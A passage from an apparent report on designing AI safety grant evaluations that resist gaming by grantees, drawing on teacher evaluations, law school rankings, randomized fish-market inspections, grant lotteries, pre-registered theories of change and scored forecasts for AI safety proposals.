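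Sometimes the rules themselves let applicants raise several evaluations at once. In 2025, applicants could accept some of their funding as a matching pledge, which the fund would pay only as other donors gave. The algorithm raised the evaluations of those who agreed, to reflect the outside money. An applicant whose donors would have given anyway could get this boost without attracting any additional money. Habryka has dropped the boost and leaves evaluators to decide how to value a pledge.

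### Evidence from schools

No funder seems to have compared using one measure with using several to judge AI safety grants. The best data come from evaluations of schoolteachers and cover both whether a combined score predicts good work and what happens when teachers' jobs depend on it.

The Gates Foundation's Measures of Effective Teaching project tested whether a combination of measures could predict how much teachers would raise their pupils' test scores. It scored about 3,000 volunteer teachers on their pupils' test gains, observers' ratings of their lessons and pupil surveys. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) combined the 2009–10 scores into a forecast for each teacher. Schools then randomly assigned classes among participating teachers of the same grade and subject for 2010–11. Many pupils ended up in a different class from the one assigned,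 so the researchers corrected for this. Groups of teachers with higher forecasts caused larger gains, by about the predicted amount. Related work in the project found that spreading the weight across the three measures made scores steadier from year to year.

The study is strong evidence that several weak measures can jointly identify good work. But the teachers had volunteered and their jobs did not depend on the scores, so they had little reason to game them. The study didn't test whether the forecast would still hold if they had more reason to.

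Washington, DC, used a similar combination to decide on teachers' dismissals and raises. Its IMPACT system, which began in 2009, mixed several classroom observations a year, some by observers from outside the school, with pupils' results and ratings of the teacher's contribution to the school. Teachers who scored below 250 out of 400 faced dismissal unless they improved within a year, and two consecutive scores of 350 or more could earn a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

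*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers just below and just above each cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the incentive. The threat of dismissal made low scorers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed raised their next score by 0.27 standard deviations. The prospect of a raise improved strong teachers' scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

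The improvement is in the IMPACT score itself, so we can't tell from these results whether teachers taught better or only performed better for observers. The departures are easier to interpret. Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017) found that when low scorers left, pupils' results rose by 0.21 standard deviations in math and 0.14 in reading, which suggests that the system was identifying weak teachers even with jobs at stake. A combined score may likewise help an AI safety funder more in deciding which groups to stop funding than in motivating the groups it keeps.

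A larger attempt did less well. The Gates Foundation and its partners spent $575 million helping three school districts and four charter-school networks use evaluations that combined several measures to decide pay, promotion and dismissal. Stecher and colleagues at RAND reported in 2018 that pupils there did not do dramatically better than pupils at similar schools elsewhere. The sites rated very few teachers as poor, perhaps because principals disliked giving bad ratings to people they worked with. Grantmakers who advise their grantees also work with the people they rate, and may be reluctant for the same reason.

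Law school rankings show how a combined measure can fail. For years *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools on about a dozen indicators, giving 40% of the weight to surveys of reputation, 25% to the selectivity of admissions, 20% to graduates' jobs and bar results, and 15% to resources. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes how schools responded, based on more than 100 interviews with deans, staff and faculty. Some moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programs, which the ranking did not then count. Others hired their own unemployed graduates for temporary jobs, or encouraged applications from people with no chance of admission so they could reject more. The University of Illinois paid at most about $100,000 a year for legal databases but reported their market value of $8.78 million as spending on students.

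The averaging formula failed even though these tricks were largely separate, mainly because better teaching barely affected most of the indicators. If real work raised each of five measures by 0.1 instead of 0.6, the funder's share in the example would be 7%, not 74%. The stakes were also very high, because the rank affected students' choices, donations and deans' jobs. Espeland and Sauder found signs that past rankings influenced the answers to the reputation surveys, so even these surveys, which no single school could easily manipulate, offered less independent information than their weight implied.

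### What it costs

Each extra measure takes time to report and adds less benefit as the list grows. When polishing is separate, going from one measure to five adds 38 points to the funder's share, but going from five to ten adds only 11. If collecting each measure used up 2% of the ideal surplus, the best number would be seven or eight with separate polishing and three with half-shared polishing.

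Panels of judges also take a lot of time. Habryka expects a new evaluator to need at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 more each quarter. Applicants spend time too, and the critical Recommender thinks the Survival and Flourishing Fund's long form deters promising projects. The fund's operator answered that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention from serious ones.

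Combined scores also look more exact than they are. The fund publishes recommendations to the nearest thousand dollars, but the curves behind them can be rough guesses. In 2026, one experienced Recommender set every applicant's curve to reach zero by $1.7 million, then changed several after a colleague disagreed. The colleague suspected that subtler errors remained.

Someone has to choose the weights. A research lab will argue that papers deserve more weight, an advocacy group will argue that bills do, and each may sincerely believe it. The S-process lets each judge weigh things privately instead of using one general formula, so the argument shifts to which judges the funder should trust. A funder that publishes a formula tells grantees exactly how much each kind of polishing will raise their score, which is the main reason some theorists favor keeping the weights secret.

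## Hidden, changing and randomly drawn criteria

A group that doesn't know which measures will count can't safely polish just one of them. Economists call a funder's deliberate uncertainty about its criteria *opacity*. A funder can create it in at least four ways:

- *Secret criteria:* the funder applies a fixed rule and doesn't publish it.
- *Rotation:* the funder changes its criteria every round, for example by counting papers one year and trainees' careers the next.
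- *A random draw:* the funder publishes a pool of measures at the start and draws a few of them after the work is done.
- *A lottery above a bar:* the funder turns down applicants who miss a published standard and picks at random among the rest.

These designs leave grantees uncertain about different things. A secret rule can leak because it already exists, but the result of a random draw can't leak before the draw happens. In a lottery, applicants may know every criterion and still not know whether they will get the money.

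The idea dates back at least to 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of a subject their examiners would test. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, he wrote that this would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood revived the argument in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004, after English hospitals had gamed published lists of precisely defined indicators. They compared a hospital's assessment to an unseen exam, for which the safest preparation is to study the whole syllabus. They recommended more randomness, accepting some loss of transparency.

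### A coin toss between two tasks

Suppose the group of ten has ten units of effort to divide between research (task A) and policy briefings (task B), and the funder wants both. Most of the group's staff are researchers, so a unit of effort earns 1.2 points on research and 1 point on briefings.

If the funder publishes equal weights, the group scores 0.5 × 12 = 6 by putting everything into research. An even split scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, so the group gives no briefings.

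Now suppose the funder announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task gets a weight of 0.9 and which gets 0.1. A group that did only research will score either 10.8 or 1.2. A group that split its effort evenly will score either 5.9 or 5.1. The averages are still 6 and 5.5, so a risk-neutral group, which cares only about the average, will still put everything into research.

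Most small nonprofits would mind a fall from 6 to 1.2 more than they would enjoy a rise from 6 to 10.8. Economists represent this with a utility function that flattens as the score rises, such as the square root. The average of √10.8 and √1.2 is 2.19, while the average of √5.9 and √5.1 is 2.34, so a group with this utility function prefers the even split. Its best choice is about six units of research and four of briefings.

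The result depends on how lopsided the weights are. In the table below, the last column gives the certain score that the group would consider equally good:

| Weights | Research | Briefings | Average score | Equally good certain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 5.71 | 5.58 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.60 | 5.53 |
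| 1 and 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.55 | 5.50 |

The second row is the worst for the funder, because the group bears more risk than it would under published weights and still gives no briefings. A funder that blurs its criteria a little may therefore get the drawbacks of opacity without any benefit.

Renewal decisions are often yes or no, which changes a group's best strategy. Suppose the funder renews the grant if the group scores at least 5 after the coin toss with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A group that puts between 4.1 and 5.1 units into research will pass however the coin lands, while a group that does only research will pass half the time. Even a risk-neutral group will then balance its work. A higher threshold can give the group a reason to gamble, because no division of effort guarantees a score above 5.45. If the funder demands 7, an even split is sure to fail, while doing only research still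 has a 50% chance of passing.

### When hiding the weights pays

The coin toss is a simplified version of a model by Ederer and colleagues, which builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory. In the model, each worker finds either task A or task B easier by a factor λ, and only the worker knows which.

Published weights work badly when grantees privately prefer one task. A funder could pay a research-minded group just enough extra for briefings to make it willing to do both. But a group that prefers briefings would choose the same terms and do only briefings. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks, however slight their preferences. A funder that cares enough about balance therefore loses a substantial amount even when those preferences are slight.

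With a coin toss, one task earns a reward of β per point and the other earns kβ, where k is less than 1. If the worker does some of each task, the difference between his two efforts is:

gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

Here r is the worker's aversion to risk. With λ = 1.2, cutting the smaller reward from half to a ninth of the larger one shrinks the gap by 77%. Doubling r halves the gap. If k is at least 1/λ (0.83 here), the worker ignores the harder task.

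The model gives a funder three conditions to check, and opacity loses to a published formula if any of them fails:

- The grantee must know something about its own preferences that the funder doesn't. A funder that knows which task a group finds easier can simply reward the other one more.
- The grantee must dislike risk enough for the coin toss to change its behavior.
- The funder must want balance strongly enough to outweigh the grantee's preference for one task.

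Opacity may not be the better choice even when all three conditions hold, because the funder must also compensate the worker for the extra risk. In numerical examples, Ederer and colleagues find that opacity does best when the worker's preference is weak, his aversion to risk is strong, and the measures contain little random error.

The first condition often fails in AI safety. A funder can already tell that a research lab would rather do research than talk to legislators, and it may not want the lab to talk to legislators at all. Opacity fits better when the tasks are parts of one job, such as finding new results and checking old ones, and only the group knows which part it would like to skip.

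The proofs also compare only simple formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published contract could match the coin toss without the risk, though they think workers would struggle to understand it. The lowest-score rule is published and fairly simple, and it also produces balance. Under it, the group of ten would put 4.5 units into research and 5.5 into briefings and would score 5.45 for certain, which is almost as good for the group as the harshest coin toss. Random choice still has one clear advantage, because the funder doesn't have to measure everything.

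### Unpredictable inspections in Chile

The most detailed field trial of unpredictable inspections took place in Chilean fish markets. The country bans fishing and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces, but many vendors sell it anyway. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency to randomize its inspections in September 2015. The trial covered 106 "circuits", groups of vendors who move together between outdoor markets on a fixed weekly pattern. The agency planned to inspect 83 circuits and leave 23 uninspected. Vendors caught with fresh hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

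The researchers independently varied the schedule and frequency of inspections. Inspectors followed a regular schedule in 39 circuits and came on days that the researchers kept changing in the other 44. They visited 49 circuits once a week and 34 more often. To check whether vendors were selling hake, 29 trained shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy it. The agency also ran an information campaign in randomly chosen neighborhoods, with letters, posters and 80,000 flyers asking people not to eat hake that month.

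The results below show how much each policy reduced the chance that a stall would sell hake in any form, beyond a fall that also occurred in the comparison markets:

| Policy | Reduction (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6 | $13.11 |
| Weekly inspections | 16 | $4.13 |
| More frequent inspections | 7 | $17.79 |
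| Information campaign | 13 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable visits did better than predictable ones by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.036). The advantage of less frequent visits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so a funder shouldn't put much weight on it.

Vendors responded to inspectors by hiding hake behind the stall, or by putting it on ice and claiming to have caught it legally in August. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that each visit discourages selling by making another visit seem more likely, but also shows the vendor what inspectors overlook. Frequent and infrequent visits worked about equally well at the start of the month, but by the end, the vendors visited more often were selling more hake. By then, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling it in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it.

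This account has two weaknesses. The researchers registered the trial in advance but not their tests of how vendors learned. The trial also lasted only a month, and their simulations suggest that frequent visits would work better in the long run, once vendors had nothing left to learn.

Regular schedules seem to have failed because vendors moved their sales. Those who met inspectors at only one market, always on the same weekday, kept selling at their other markets. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the agency chose which markets to visit within each circuit. Chile's government later expanded the information campaign instead of the inspections, expecting vendors to keep finding new ways to evade inspectors.

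Two other studies found similar behavior. In some American cities, official monitors recorded particle pollution only once every six days, on a known schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Eric Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was dirtier on the days between. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped cause the difference. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of police checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India. Checkpoints that rotated among three places cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while checkpoints that stayed at the best single place had no significant effect.

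In all three cases the rule was public. Vendors knew selling hake was illegal, and drivers knew they shouldn't drink and drive. The authorities varied only when or where they checked, and sometimes did not vary even that. These studies therefore support unpredictable checks on published criteria, but provide very little evidence about hiding the criteria.

They also involve conduct that an inspector can recognize. A shopper either can or can't buy a hake, but a grantmaker who arrives unannounced still has to judge whether the research is any good. The lesson about timing may apply more easily. A group that knows its grantmaker will call in the last month of the grant can save its best demonstration for then, and a call at a random time would show more of its ordinary work. The lesson about frequency is less likely to apply. A grantmaker who speaks to a group every other week does reveal what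 impresses her, but unlike a fish inspector, she also learns enough about the work to notice when something is missing.

### The case against secret criteria

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether hiding a system protects it. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, and the field eventually adopted his view. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system can help, because attackers must first work out how it operates. They object to obscurity as the main protection, because it gives designers a false sense of security and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the flaws.

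A funder can apply Kerckhoffs's test by assuming that every grantee has read its criteria. If the criteria would still be hard to game, keeping them secret adds a little protection. If the criteria are a count of papers, the measure is bad, and keeping it secret prevents anyone from pointing that out.

Criteria are hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. In AI safety, anyone can see which groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports and how much it gives them. Chilean vendors also seem to have learned from each other. In uninspected markets within ten kilometers of an inspected one, about 4% of vendors were hiding or freezing hake, compared with none in more distant markets.

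Partial knowledge of the criteria can be worse than full knowledge, for honest grantees as well as the funder. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a bank that designs its lending rule expecting applicants to game it, then keeps the rule secret. Applicants guess the rule from the cases they know about. The *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule.

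Suppose a funder wants to support groups whose tools at least two other labs really use. It expects each applicant to persuade one friendly lab to install the tool for appearances, so it requires three. If the requirement is public, a group with two real users finds a third and passes. If it is secret, a group with a friend on the panel hears the right number, but another group with two real users may hear that two is enough, stop there, and be turned down although it deserved the money.

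Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can make a bank's decisions much less accurate even if applicants guess the criteria almost correctly. Many applicants aim to do just enough to pass, so a small mistake about where the bar is leaves many of them below it. Secrecy can also make the decisions more accurate, if the applicants' mistakes happen to cancel the bank's. In experiments with data on loan requests, secrecy could do disproportionate harm to people with few social connections. Their equivalents in AI safety would be researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London who don't know any grantmakers.

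The theoretical paper *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) also finds that full opacity isn't always best, even for the decision-maker, and suggests that regulators could limit how vague a rule may be without requiring full disclosure. The model doesn't determine where a grant program should set that limit, but a funder could reasonably publish what it values and leave the exact weights uncertain.

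The best argument for keeping some criteria secret is that the available measures of AI safety work are poor. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that serious gaming is usually possible only when a measure is a weak proxy for what the decision-maker wants. If a measure closely tracks good work, the easiest way to score well is to do good work, so publishing the measure does no harm. By that reasoning, an AI safety funder may be justified in keeping criteria secret, while a malaria charity's funder is not.

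AI safety funders already say which topics they favor while staying vague about how they judge proposals. Open Philanthropy, for example, starred its favorite topics but weighed proposals without a formula. This approach resembles a variant that Ederer and colleagues analyze, in which the funder looks at the results before choosing which measure to reward more. In their model, this works at least as well as choosing by coin toss. A worker who neglects a task should expect the funder to pick that task, since that reduces the payment.

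But a grantmaker who likes a group might pick its strongest measure instead, and outsiders could not tell this favoritism from sound judgment. A vague funder also gives honest applicants little guidance, so they would probably read even more into a grantmaker's passing remarks.

A funder that wants to keep its criteria secret during a round could give a sealed copy to an outsider beforehand and publish it afterwards. Applicants could then check that the funder had followed its criteria, although the published copy would help everyone game the next round if the criteria stayed the same. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* similarly suggests disclosing the gameable parts of a system to an auditor or oversight body.

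### Changing the criteria each round

Rotating criteria makes leaks less useful, because last year's criteria may not count this year. The effect depends heavily on when grantees learn of the change.

If the funder announces the new criteria at the start of each round, the group of ten has no reason to balance its work within a round. It will do only research in the year when research has a weight of 0.9, and give only briefings the next year, when briefings have that weight. Over two years the funder gets ten units of each, and the group bears no risk. This is a good result if the tasks can wait, but a bad one if legislators forget the group during its research year or the hard problem needs two years of continuous attention.

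If the funder doesn't announce the change, grantees will prepare for the criteria they remember. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. Compared with publishing each rule, hiding it can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give to older rules. When γ is 0.9, this is a factor of ten. A typical funder would do better than the worst case, but the result is discouraging for a field in which grantees remember old criteria for a long time and have few rounds to learn from.

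Rotation also makes it harder to compare a group with its past. If a funder counts papers in 2026 and trainees' careers in 2027, a higher score could mean that the group improved or only that the measure changed. The funder could keep two or three measures constant and rotate the others. Grantees would then know to focus on the constant measures, so those should be the hardest to inflate.

### Drawing measures from a published pool

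A random draw avoids most of the problems of secrecy. The funder publishes every measure that might count, which guides honest groups and gives outsiders the same information as insiders. The funder can also name a public lottery in advance and use its winning numbers to make the draw, so that no grantmaker can pick the measure on which a friend does best. This design passes Kerckhoffs's test because the method is public and the only secret is the winning numbers, which don't exist until the lottery is held.

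The draw also saves money. In the earlier example, real work raises every measure while each kind of polishing raises only one. If the funder averages eight such measures, it can get at most 82% of the ideal surplus, and if collecting each measure uses up 2% of that surplus, 66% is left. If the funder instead publishes the same eight measures and draws two at random, the group's average reward is unchanged, so a risk-neutral group behaves the same way. The funder then collects only two measures and keeps 78%.

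This benefit doesn't depend on the grantee being risk-averse, because real work improves its evaluation whichever measures are drawn, while polishing usually doesn't. The benefit of the coin toss between research and briefings did depend on risk aversion, because both tasks were valuable and the group needed a reason to do the one it found harder.

Drawing measures at random doesn't deter polishing that helps on all of them, such as good writing, so the funder should fill the pool with measures that take different tricks to game. The funder could also draw within a measure, for example by having an outside researcher read a paper picked at random from everything the group produced instead of its best one. Splitting one result into three papers would then be risky, because the researcher might get the one with the least content.

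Drawing fewer measures makes each decision depend more on luck. Suppose a good group has done badly on two of the eight measures for reasons outside its control. If the funder draws two measures at random, there is a 46% chance of drawing at least one of those and a 4% chance of drawing both.

Randomly drawn criteria will hurt small groups most. A large organization with several funders can survive a bad draw, so it is close to risk-neutral, and picking the evaluated task at random will hardly change what it does. A group of ten that depends on one grant will change its behavior, but it will also risk closing. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the employer has to pay the worker for bearing risk, because otherwise he would turn the job down. A dominant AI safety funder could make its grantees bear the risk without compensating them.

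One remedy is to promise six or twelve months of further funding to any group that loses its grant after a draw. This makes the draw less frightening, so it has less effect on how the group divides its work. The trade-off seems worthwhile for small groups, since the draw still saves on measurement.

### Lotteries above a bar

A lottery among qualified applicants reduces how much an applicant can gain by being slightly more impressive than the others, though it doesn't hide what the funder wants.

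The Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some of its research grants by lottery in 2013. Suppose an AI safety funder has 100 applicants and enough money for 20, and 40 of them meet its standard. If it ranks them, the group in 21st place can gain a whole grant by moving up one place. If it draws lots among the 40, each has a 50% chance, and polishing a proposal that already meets the standard doesn't improve its chances.

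In the earlier model, this halves the stakes, which helps the funder if the stakes were too high and hurts it if they were already right.

When winners are drawn at random from the applicants who pass a bar, the temptation to game moves to the bar. A group just below it can still go from no chance to a 50% chance by polishing its application a little. If ten such groups pass this way, everyone's chance falls to 40%, including that of honest applicants. A low and simple bar helps, since few serious groups would need to polish anything to pass it.

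The lottery also ignores what the funder knows about the applicants above the bar. If the best 20 of the 40 are worth 10 each and the others are worth 6, and the funder can tell them apart, choosing at random loses a fifth of the value. If the funder can't tell them apart, the lottery loses nothing and spares reviewers the work of ranking. This second case may be common, because a hurried reviewer probably can't tell which of two decent proposals is better, though she may be able to tell that a third is hopeless.

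Funders who make hits-based grants have more to lose from a lottery, since most of the value may come from one or two proposals, and each of these would be dropped half the time. These funders could fund the few applicants that a judge feels strongly about and draw lots among the others above the bar. Applicants would then have a reason to try to win over a single judge, as they already do under the S-process, but charm would not affect which of the remaining proposals were funded.

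## Theories of change and predictions recorded in advance

Random draws and lotteries reduce what a group can gain by polishing, but the group can still redefine its goals afterwards. Suppose the group of ten set out to detect concealed intentions but produced four papers on easier questions. At renewal it can claim that those papers were the plan. The funder may remember a more ambitious plan, but most proposals are vague enough to fit either one.

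*Pre-registration* removes that freedom by having the group record its plans, predictions and tests before it knows the results, in a dated form that it can't alter. Medical researchers and psychologists have done this for years, so there is plenty of evidence about it, though almost all of it concerns journal articles rather than grants.

### How to record a plan

1. Write the causal chain from the grant to lower risk, including the steps that other people would have to take.
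2. Attach to each step an event that an outsider could observe, with a deadline.
3. Give the probability that the event will happen by then.
4. Write *resolution criteria*, the rule that decides whether the prediction came true, and list what doesn't count.
5. Name the person who will apply the rule, preferably someone outside both the group and the funder.
6. State the result that would end the project.
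7. Deposit the plan with a service that stamps the date and keeps every version.
8. Allow changes only as dated amendments that leave the original visible.

Some AI researchers already record their plans in advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, deposited its protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and lists where it departed from that protocol. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, recorded each planned analysis in its code repository before the relevant data existed, and labels one comparison as a later addition. However, people who make changes to a repository can often set the dates themselves, so a grantee should deposit its plan with somebody else.

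Suppose the group of ten starts its two-year grant in January 2027. Its research staff might register this chain:

| Step | Observable event | Deadline | Chance if the previous step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build practice cases | The group publishes 40 models, half of them trained to conceal a goal | June 30, 2027 | 85% |
| Detect concealment | On 40 new models, the detector catches at least 16 of 20 that conceal a goal and wrongly flags at most one of the others | December 31, 2027 | 35% |
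| Confirm the result | An outside team repeats it on a larger model without the group's help | June 30, 2028 | 60% |
| Reach users | An AI company reports using the detector in a published safety evaluation | December 31, 2028 | 25% |
| Change a decision | A company delays or alters a release because of the detector | December 31, 2029 | 10% |

Multiplying down the last column gives a 30% chance of a working detector, an 18% chance of outside confirmation, a 4% chance that a company uses the detector and a less than 0.5% chance that a release changes. A funder that makes hits-based grants might still pay for this project. But it would know that the project will most likely fail at the second step, and it could examine the evidence for that 35% most closely.

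The resolution criteria matter most at that step. An outside lab should supply the 40 new models after the group has frozen its detector, and the group should get one attempt. Otherwise the group could keep adjusting the detector until it passed. The group also states that it will end the project if the detector catches fewer than 12 of the 20. If it catches 12 to 15, the group gets six more months. The policy staff would register a separate chain, since progress on the detector wouldn't show whether their briefings had worked.

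A recorded plan makes it hard for a group to misreport what it intended. It does less to prevent effort shifting, because the group will put its effort into the events it registered. It does nothing to stop a group from tailoring its plan to the funder's preferences. The group can write a theory of change that includes all of the funder's priority topics, and nobody will have evidence against it until the first prediction's deadline.

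### Scoring the predictions

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the group says 35%, its score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42 if the detector passes and 0.35² = 0.12 if the detector fails.

Honesty is the best policy under this rule. If the true chance is q, the expected score is:

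q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The group can't change q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is, but it can make the other term zero by stating p = q. If the true chance is 35%, a group that honestly says 35% expects a score of 0.23, and a group that says 70% expects 0.35.

But the group can choose what to predict. A 98% prediction that it will publish an annual report has an expected score of 0.02. Adding four such predictions to the honest 35% one would cut its average expected score from 0.23 to 0.06, although the group would know no more about AI.

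A funder can remove this gain by asking an outsider to forecast the same events and crediting the group only with the difference between the two scores. The expected credit is the outsider's squared error minus the group's, (r − q)² − (p − q)², where r is the outsider's probability:

| Event | True chance | Group says | Outsider says | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an annual report | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.00 |
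| Detector passes, honest forecast | 35% | 35% | 20% | +0.02 |
| Detector passes, inflated forecast | 35% | 70% | 20% | −0.10 |
| Hires a researcher who has privately accepted | 99% | 99% | 50% | +0.24 |

The funder should add these credits up, because averaging them would let a group hide an expected loss on one prediction among many easy ones.

In the last row, the group gets more than ten times as much credit for a fact it has kept to itself as for an honest view of a hard problem. The outsider should therefore question the group before forecasting, or choose the events to be forecast. The outsider should also record a forecast before seeing the group's numbers, because copying them would leave the group with no credit.

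A group can also make its own predictions come true. If it predicts a 2% chance that it will hold a workshop and the outsider predicts 60%, the group can earn a credit of 0.36 by cancelling the workshop. So a funder shouldn't renew grants based on these credits. They are more useful for deciding how far to trust the probabilities in the group's next application.

Even then, scoring won't stop a group from exaggerating if enough money depends on its forecast. Suppose each ten percentage points that the group adds to its headline probability raise its chance of a $4 million grant by two points, which is worth $80,000. The expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, and the group will keep exaggerating until another percentage point would add as much to the penalty as to its expected funding. To hold the exaggeration to ten points, the funder would have to set the penalty at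 $4 million per full point of Brier score, as much as the grant itself, so an independent estimate of the probability would be cheaper.

### How well funders predict their own grants

The longest record of grant predictions comes from a funder's staff, not its grantees. At Open Philanthropy, grant investigators could add predictions to the internal write-up for each grant, usually with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 of these predictions across all the foundation's causes. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

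The staff's average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on different questions. The staff were mostly well *calibrated*, meaning that events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which forecasters call *resolution*. Resolution lowered their score from 0.25 by 0.037, and imperfect calibration raised it by about 0.004. Prieto notes that staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

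Events that staff thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight of these predictions had resolved, so the size of the overconfidence is uncertain, but well-calibrated forecasters would do this badly less than 4% of the time. It looks like investigators were overselling their grants, and an investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound certain.

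The process had weaknesses that a grantee could exploit. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could choose events that were easy to predict or interpret an ambiguous result favorably. One investigator gave an 80% chance that the foundation would want to renew a grant, an outcome the investigator could help bring about. Staff hadn't yet assessed 487 overdue predictions, in many cases because they were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal.

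GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, later found similar problems. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 from 2021 to 2023. Staff had been slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. They and their grantees were also often optimistic about timelines. In one case, researchers gave a 60% chance that their estimate for a chlorine-dispenser program would reach a certain cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but they lacked the data to update the estimate in time. Resolution criteria should therefore cover what happens if nobody collects the evidence.

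GiveWell also compares the results of past grants with its original estimates. One program turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as predicted, because it reached twice as many children at half the cost per child. AI safety funders can make such comparisons only for the intermediate steps in a theory of change.

All this is direct evidence that a large funder can record and score its own predictions for years. It doesn't show that doing so changed which grants the funder made or what any grantee did.

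### Forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

Outside forecasts used to be expensive, but AI systems have made rough ones very cheap. In March 2025, GiveWell paid the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. $72,000 for predictions about US foreign aid. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecaster, used it on 18 open AI safety proposals at three donation levels each. The 54 scenarios cost $57, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*.

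The company wanted one standard for advocacy, research and journalism alike. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after August 1, 2026. It then wrote a specific event for each group. These are eight of them:

| Group | Event | Chance with no donation | Chance with the full request | Request |
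|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US, or the European Parliament, appear on its campaign statements | 39% | 70% | $1 million |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its new findings | 40% | 59% | $1.13 million |
| GPAI Policy Lab | A recognized institution uses, pilots or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | 11% | 27% | $2.47 million |
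| Transluce | Two AI companies or government safety institutes document using its tools | 21% | 31% | $1.96 million |
| Forethought | Two official documents cite its new research as a basis for action | 12% | 21% | $2.9 million |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | 7% | 15% | $450,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 81% | $171,000 |
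| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety organizations use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | $589,000 |

The difference between the two percentages is an estimate of counterfactual impact on that event. It accounts for other donors who might step in if this one gave nothing. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a forum post by a FutureSearch employee, explains why the question has to be about the donation's causal effect. Donors pick projects that look promising, so a donation is evidence that a project will succeed, and a careless forecaster would count that evidence as an effect of the money.

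Strict criteria lowered many of the odds. ControlAI claimed more than 125 supporters in the UK and 30 in Canada, but the forecaster counted only 120 to 130 in total because it excluded members of devolved legislatures and anyone not listed by name. To reach 250, the group would need about four new signatures a month for 29 months. PauseAI US needs all ten signatures on a single document. Forethought already advises staff at AI companies, but officials rarely credit think tanks in their documents. The AI Futures Project can't count work it published before August 2026 towards its event, including its widely cited scenario "AI 2027".

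Anybody can check an official citation, and it is difficult to fake, but it misses most of what a policy group does. For example, FutureSearch says that many AI companies and government institutes already use Transluce's tools in private but rarely name them in public. It expected a donation to Transluce to help mainly by paying for a push to make these users disclose more. That may be worth doing, but it would raise Transluce's score on this measure without improving its tools.

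If a funder tied renewals to these events, groups would soon find easier ways to produce them. A think tank could ask a friendly official for a footnote, or reissue an old report under a new title to get past the cutoff date. The funder could widen the criteria without making them vaguer by letting the named resolver accept a company's confidential statement that it used the tool and for what purpose.

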